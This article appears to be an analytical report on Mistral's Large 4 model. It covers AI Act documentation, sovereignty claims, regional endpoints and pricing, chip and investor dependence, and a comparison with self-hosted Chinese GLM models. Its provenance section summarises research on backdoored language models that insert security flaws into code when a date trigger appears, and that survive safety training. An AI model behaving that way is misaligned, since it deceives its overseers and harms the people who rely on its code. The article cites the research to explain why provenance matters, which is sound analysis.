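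Much of the technical information is public. Mistral listed the parameter count, the size of the vision encoder and the supported features in its documentation on October 6, and released the weights with a model card and instructions for running the model. This covers part of what companies building on Large 4 need to know. The technical report, still pending at the end of October, could add more.

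The training summary is the most important document to look for, because every provider has to publish one by the time its model goes on the market. In the Commission's template, providers are asked to list the main public datasets and the most heavily used websites, and to state whether they used their customers' data. They are also asked which models wrote any synthetic data, which could help explain Large 4's answers about Tiananmen.

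Mistral has published such a summary for Ministral 3 8B, so it knows the procedure. Its documentation page for the Large 4 preview did not include one, but Mistral keeps its legal documents on a separate website and may have put it elsewhere. If there was no summary anywhere on October 6, Mistral was very probably in breach of the Act, regardless of the model's licence or how much computation Mistral used.

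## The claim to be a sovereign alternative

Mistral presents Large 4 as a way to use advanced AI without depending on an American or Chinese supplier. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) described the launch as a bet that European "sovereignty" can win customers. The claim is strongest for an organisation that runs the October 29 weights on its own servers, because nobody can take that copy away. The claim is weaker for the chips, which are American-designed, and for the next version, which only Mistral can provide.

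### What Mistral means by sovereign AI

In August 2026, Mistral (2026) defined sovereign AI as AI that keeps "data, intelligence, compute, and operations under the customer's control". Under this definition, the customer decides where its data goes, can adapt the model and keep the adapted version, and chooses the servers and which country's law applies to them. The customer can also monitor and improve the system without handing that work to an outside platform.

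Mistral published this definition, which doesn't mention Europe, when it announced a partnership with HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company. A French supplier is as foreign to a Saudi bank as a Chinese one is. By Mistral's definition, the developer's nationality doesn't matter as long as the developer can't interfere.

"Sovereign" covers at least six kinds of control, and Large 4 does better on some than on others:

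| Control over | Large 4 on the customer's own servers | Large 4 through Mistral's European service |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The customer keeps a permanent copy | Mistral keeps them and chooses the version |
| The place of processing | The customer's building | A data centre in the EU or a neighbouring country |
| The operator and its law | The customer, under its own country's law | Mistral, under European law |
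| The chips | American-designed | American-designed |
| The capital | Investors can't affect the copy | Investors could influence the service |
| The next version | Mistral decides | Mistral decides |

On October 6, Mistral promised a European deployment that it would run itself, "independently of other digital service providers and under European law". This matters because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Paris. Mistral does business in the United States, so American courts may have some power over it, but they have much less than they do over Microsoft or Amazon.

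### A request to the European service

Software can send requests to Large 4 through a global, European or American endpoint (an address that receives API requests). The global endpoint is the default, and according to Mistral's *Regional inference*, the company does not commit to any location for it. A ministry that asks Large 4 to summarise a confidential letter but forgets to choose a region could therefore have the letter processed outside Europe.

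The European endpoint uses data centres in the EU and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). The model may therefore read the letter and write the summary outside the EU, in Switzerland for example.

This option costs 10% more for every kind of token, which brings Large 4 to $0.77 per million input tokens and $2.31 per million output tokens. Analysing a 100,000-token report costs ten cents instead of nine. In late August, before Large 4 came out, Mistral's *Pricing* also listed "Enterprise APIs", which combined regional controls with service commitments, higher usage limits and premium support, at 75% above the normal price. With a 75% surcharge, analysing the same report would cost about 16 cents.

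The regional option has three gaps. Mistral may handle account settings, billing and usage statistics elsewhere, so information about who uses the model and how much can leave the region even if the text they send it doesn't. Companies that process data for Mistral may also receive limited transfers outside the region. The regional endpoints don't support stored files, batches of requests or Mistral's hosted agents, and Mistral warns that its regional guarantees don't apply to work that depends on an unsupported feature.

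The endpoints do support function calling, in which the model sends a request to the customer's own software, for example to search an archive. A ministry could build a document assistant this way, but it would have to write and run the search software itself.

Whichever region the customer chooses, Mistral usually keeps the letter for 30 days unless it has granted the customer zero data retention. The customer must apply for this exemption and give a legitimate reason, and Mistral can refuse. The exemption covers single requests that don't need stored data, but not agents, conversations, uploaded files or the Vibe assistant. A separate setting stops Mistral from using eligible data for training.

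A careful ministry would write the region, the permitted transfers and the retention period into its contract, because Mistral can change its documentation. It should also ask for a right to audit. Mistral recommends that customers log the endpoint they call, but a record of where the ministry sent the letter doesn't prove where Mistral processed it.

### American chips and Microsoft's money

Large 4 runs on Nvidia chips. "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe," Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, said of such chips at a conference in June, according to Fortune (2026). He added that the aim for now was "getting control where we can".

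If the US stopped chip exports to Europe, the chips already in Mistral's data centres would keep working, but Mistral would struggle to replace them and could hardly build the gigawatt of capacity it wants by 2030. Europe would have some leverage, because the factories that make Nvidia's chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. That makes a complete cut-off less likely, but it would not supply Mistral with chips if a cut-off happened.

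Mistral also relies on an American company to help pay for its expansion. Dastin's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* reported in July that Microsoft would spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European computing infrastructure. Microsoft's cloud customers will be able to use Mistral's data centres in France. The deal gives Mistral a large and reliable source of income, but depending on one American customer for that much of its growth makes Mistral less independent than its advertising suggests.

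### Who owns Mistral

Mistral is a French company with shareholders from several continents. Three investors led its September 2026 round. Samsung is South Korean, PSG Equity is American, and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund is managed by the Swedish firm EQT. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists Advent, funds and accounts managed by BlackRock, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg as the new investors. Advent and BlackRock are also American.

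The existing investors that took part are also a mix of European and American institutions. Pulse 2.0's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion Series D At More Than €21 Billion Valuation* lists ASML, BNP Paribas and the French state bank Bpifrance alongside Nvidia and the American funds Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed. Microsoft owns a stake but did not join this round.

The largest known outside stake is European. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that ASML became Mistral's main shareholder in September 2025, with about 11%. The 2026 round sold at most 14% of the company:

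€3 billion / €21 billion ≈ 14%

ASML probably still owns around a tenth of Mistral. Its stake would have shrunk to a little over 9% if it had bought nothing in that round, but it did buy shares. Samsung would have had to supply about €2 billion of the €3 billion to overtake ASML, which is unlikely with two co-leads and more than a dozen other investors.

None of the new investors could have gained control through the September round, and French law lets the government block a foreign takeover of a company that develops critical technology. But the announcements do not include the combined American stake or the voting rights. Those figures would matter if Mistral wanted its own service to meet SecNumCloud, the French state's strictest security standard for cloud providers, which limits non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% together.

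Even if an American company bought Mistral tomorrow, customers with their own copy of the weights could keep using it under the same licence.

### The next version

A customer keeps control of an old copy, but it soon falls behind newer models. Large 4 scores far higher than Medium 3.5, which was only six months old when the preview opened. A ministry that can't get a successor to Large 4 would soon be using a weak model, although it could still retrain that model for its own tasks.

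Mistral has not given customers a binding promise that Large 4's successor will have open weights or the same licence. Large 4's licence is already more restrictive than Large 3's.

Having less money than its American rivals is another risk for Mistral. *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* (Landauro and Howcroft) put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion in September, about 40 times Mistral's. Large 4 shows that Mistral can build a useful model for much less than those rivals spend, but Mistral is less able to absorb a failed training run.

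### Three ways for a ministry to use Large 4

A European ministry can use Mistral's European service, run the weights itself, or go through an American cloud company:

| | Mistral's European service | Own servers | US cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the text | Mistral | The ministry | The cloud company |
| Main foreign legal risk | Limited | Very small | A US order to the cloud company |
| If the supplier stops | Access ends | The model keeps working | Access ends |
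| Main cost | Tokens, plus 10% | Servers and specialist staff | Tokens or rented servers |
| Who installs updates | Mistral | The ministry | The cloud company |

For routine work, the European service is probably the cheapest way to keep processing in the region. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 staff who each send ten requests a day, with 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output per request. That adds up to 500 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens a day:

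500 × $0.77 + 50 × $2.31 ≈ $500 a day

Over 250 working days, the bill is about $125,000, of which only $11,000 is the regional surcharge. A suitable server costs several hundred thousand dollars, not including staff to run it. But if the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning for each request, the annual bill rises to about $414,000. Owning the hardware then looks more attractive, although the ministry would probably need several servers for that much work.

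A ministry's own servers are the best choice for secret material and for services that must keep working during a political dispute. The ministry can disconnect them from the internet completely. But it then has to install security updates, replace broken hardware and keep staff who can do both, which many ministries would find harder than buying the servers.

The third option is convenient if the ministry already uses an American cloud, because the contract, accounts and security checks are in place. Its weakness is legal. In June 2025, a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval.

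Under the July deal, Microsoft's cloud, Azure, can also run on Mistral's chips in France. This changes where the processing happens, but Microsoft is still in charge of the service as "the integration and compliance layer" (cloudmagazin, 2026). A ministry that wants protection from American law should therefore buy directly from Mistral, even if both services run in the same building.

Azure Local, which runs Microsoft's software in the customer's own data centre, is much closer to self-hosting. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) say their partnership extends to "fully disconnected operations". The ministry would still depend on Microsoft for updates to the surrounding software.

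Numspot, a French cloud company whose founders include Bouygues Telecom and Dassault Systèmes, could offer a compromise. It plans to run Mistral's models on a managed SecNumCloud platform for public and regulated organisations, according to LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026). The article appeared three weeks before the preview, so it does not show that Numspot offers Large 4.

### "Developed in the US or Europe"

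On October 6, Mistral wrote that the preview was "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe". This comparison excludes leading closed models such as Claude and GPT, the Chinese models that were Large 4's closest rivals, and any models from South Korea, Canada or the Gulf.

On the same day, Stanciuc reported the claim as "the most powerful open-weight AI system outside China", which is slightly broader because it covers every country except China.

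The published scores support the narrower claim. They also explain its wording, since two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, score higher than Large 4 on the Intelligence Index. Mistral's comparison is the right one for a defence ministry that bans Chinese models, but it does not mean that Large 4 is the best open model available to a company without such a ban.

### Support from officials and adoption since October

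European governments have supported Mistral with speeches and money. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes the company as Emmanuel Macron's standard-bearer for French innovation. France has invested through Bpifrance, and another state institution, Caisse des Dépôts, has bought future computing capacity. Luxembourg is an investor and a public-sector customer.

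This support shows that governments want a European supplier. It is weaker evidence that Large 4 is good, because some of the demand would exist for almost any capable European model. Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack* similarly describes public-sector and defence work as a way into budgets reserved for European control.

Mistral had government customers before October. Dastin reports that it has won business from the French armed forces, and 150sec lists public-sector work in France, Luxembourg, Singapore, the Netherlands, England and Switzerland. Since October, no government seems to have announced that it runs Large 4 in a public service, though security agencies may have tested the preview.

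Companies provide a little more evidence. On November 17, La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026) reported that Airbus was extending its May aerospace agreement with Mistral to cybersecurity. This suggests that Airbus trusts Mistral as a supplier, but doesn't by itself prove that Airbus uses Large 4. Orange Cyberdefense is still at the early-access stage, and Booz Allen, which praises Large 4's "data-sovereign deployment", is an American consultancy.

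Customers who talk about sovereignty tend to emphasise continuity. In Mistral's August announcement, Luis Maroto, the head of the travel technology company Amadeus, said that capacity, control over deployment and "operating continuity" were becoming more important. Mistral also wrote that most of its customers ran its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. If so, control over deployment is already a normal reason to buy from Mistral, but the announcement predates Large 4, which is much harder to host than Mistral's smaller models.

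Critics mostly object to how far Mistral stretches the word "sovereign". Raconteur points out that Mistral sells through Microsoft, Google and Amazon while urging Europeans to move their AI off American infrastructure, but regards this as commercial necessity rather than hypocrisy. On October 9, Le Recul said the claim that Large 4 was sovereign from end to end was only partly accurate. The October 29 release has since resolved its objection about the missing weights and licence.

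In a criticism of Large 3 that applies equally to Large 4, Liesenfeld accepted that open weights help with local control of data but argued that nobody can properly test a model's compliance without documentation of its training data.

### The case for a self-hosted Chinese model

A French ministry could download a GLM model instead of Large 4, install it on the same Nvidia servers and disconnect them from the internet. The ministry would have the same control over the weights, where data is processed and who runs the model, and it would depend on the same American chips. Mistral accepts much of this argument, since it hosts GLM models for its customers.

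Mistral's supporters often argue for open weights in ways that apply equally well to GLM. Arthur Mensch argued in an interview with WIRED that running open-weight models on domestic infrastructure is one of the few ways European businesses can guarantee uninterrupted access. Nicolas Granatino, who holds a stake in Mistral, told WIRED that countries outside the US and China should take part in open source "because it takes leverage away", though downloading a Chinese model also does this.

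One reply concerns provenance, meaning where a model comes from and how its developer made it. Mistral advertises Large 4's "clear lineage from inception to release". Provenance matters because a developer can hide behaviour in a model's parameters. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A ministry could test a model for months without trying the prompt that triggers the fault, so it has good reason to care who trained the model.

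There is no evidence that Z.ai has hidden anything of this kind in GLM. Outsiders can't check Large 4's lineage, because Mistral keeps the training data private. Large 4's refusals to write about Tiananmen show that a European developer can also release a model with unwanted political behaviour. Large 4's provenance is an advantage mainly for customers who already trust Mistral.

They do have some grounds for that trust. A French ministry can sue Mistral in a French court, and European regulators can demand its documents and fine it. Z.ai also has duties under the AI Act when it offers a model in Europe, but its staff, offices and assets are mostly in China, where European authorities have little power. Chinese law also requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. A ministry that found a suspicious fault in Large 4 would have a much better chance of getting an explanation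 than one that found a similar fault in a Z.ai model.

The industrial argument for buying from Mistral is that it helps Europe keep the skills and computers needed to build later models. Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, told Landauro and Howcroft that it was important for Europe to have its own AI provider. If European customers all chose Chinese models and the Chinese laboratories then stopped publishing their weights, Europe might no longer have a company able to build a replacement.

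Keeping a European laboratory alive is a good reason for a government to support Mistral, but a weak one for a single company choosing a coding model. The company would bear all the disadvantages of using a worse model, while everyone would share the benefit of the laboratory's survival. Governments can deal with this by funding research or buying from Mistral, as several already do.

An organisation with its own servers can also keep copies of both models. It could use Large 4 for work that requires a European supplier and GLM where GLM performs better, and no one in Paris or Beijing could take those copies away.
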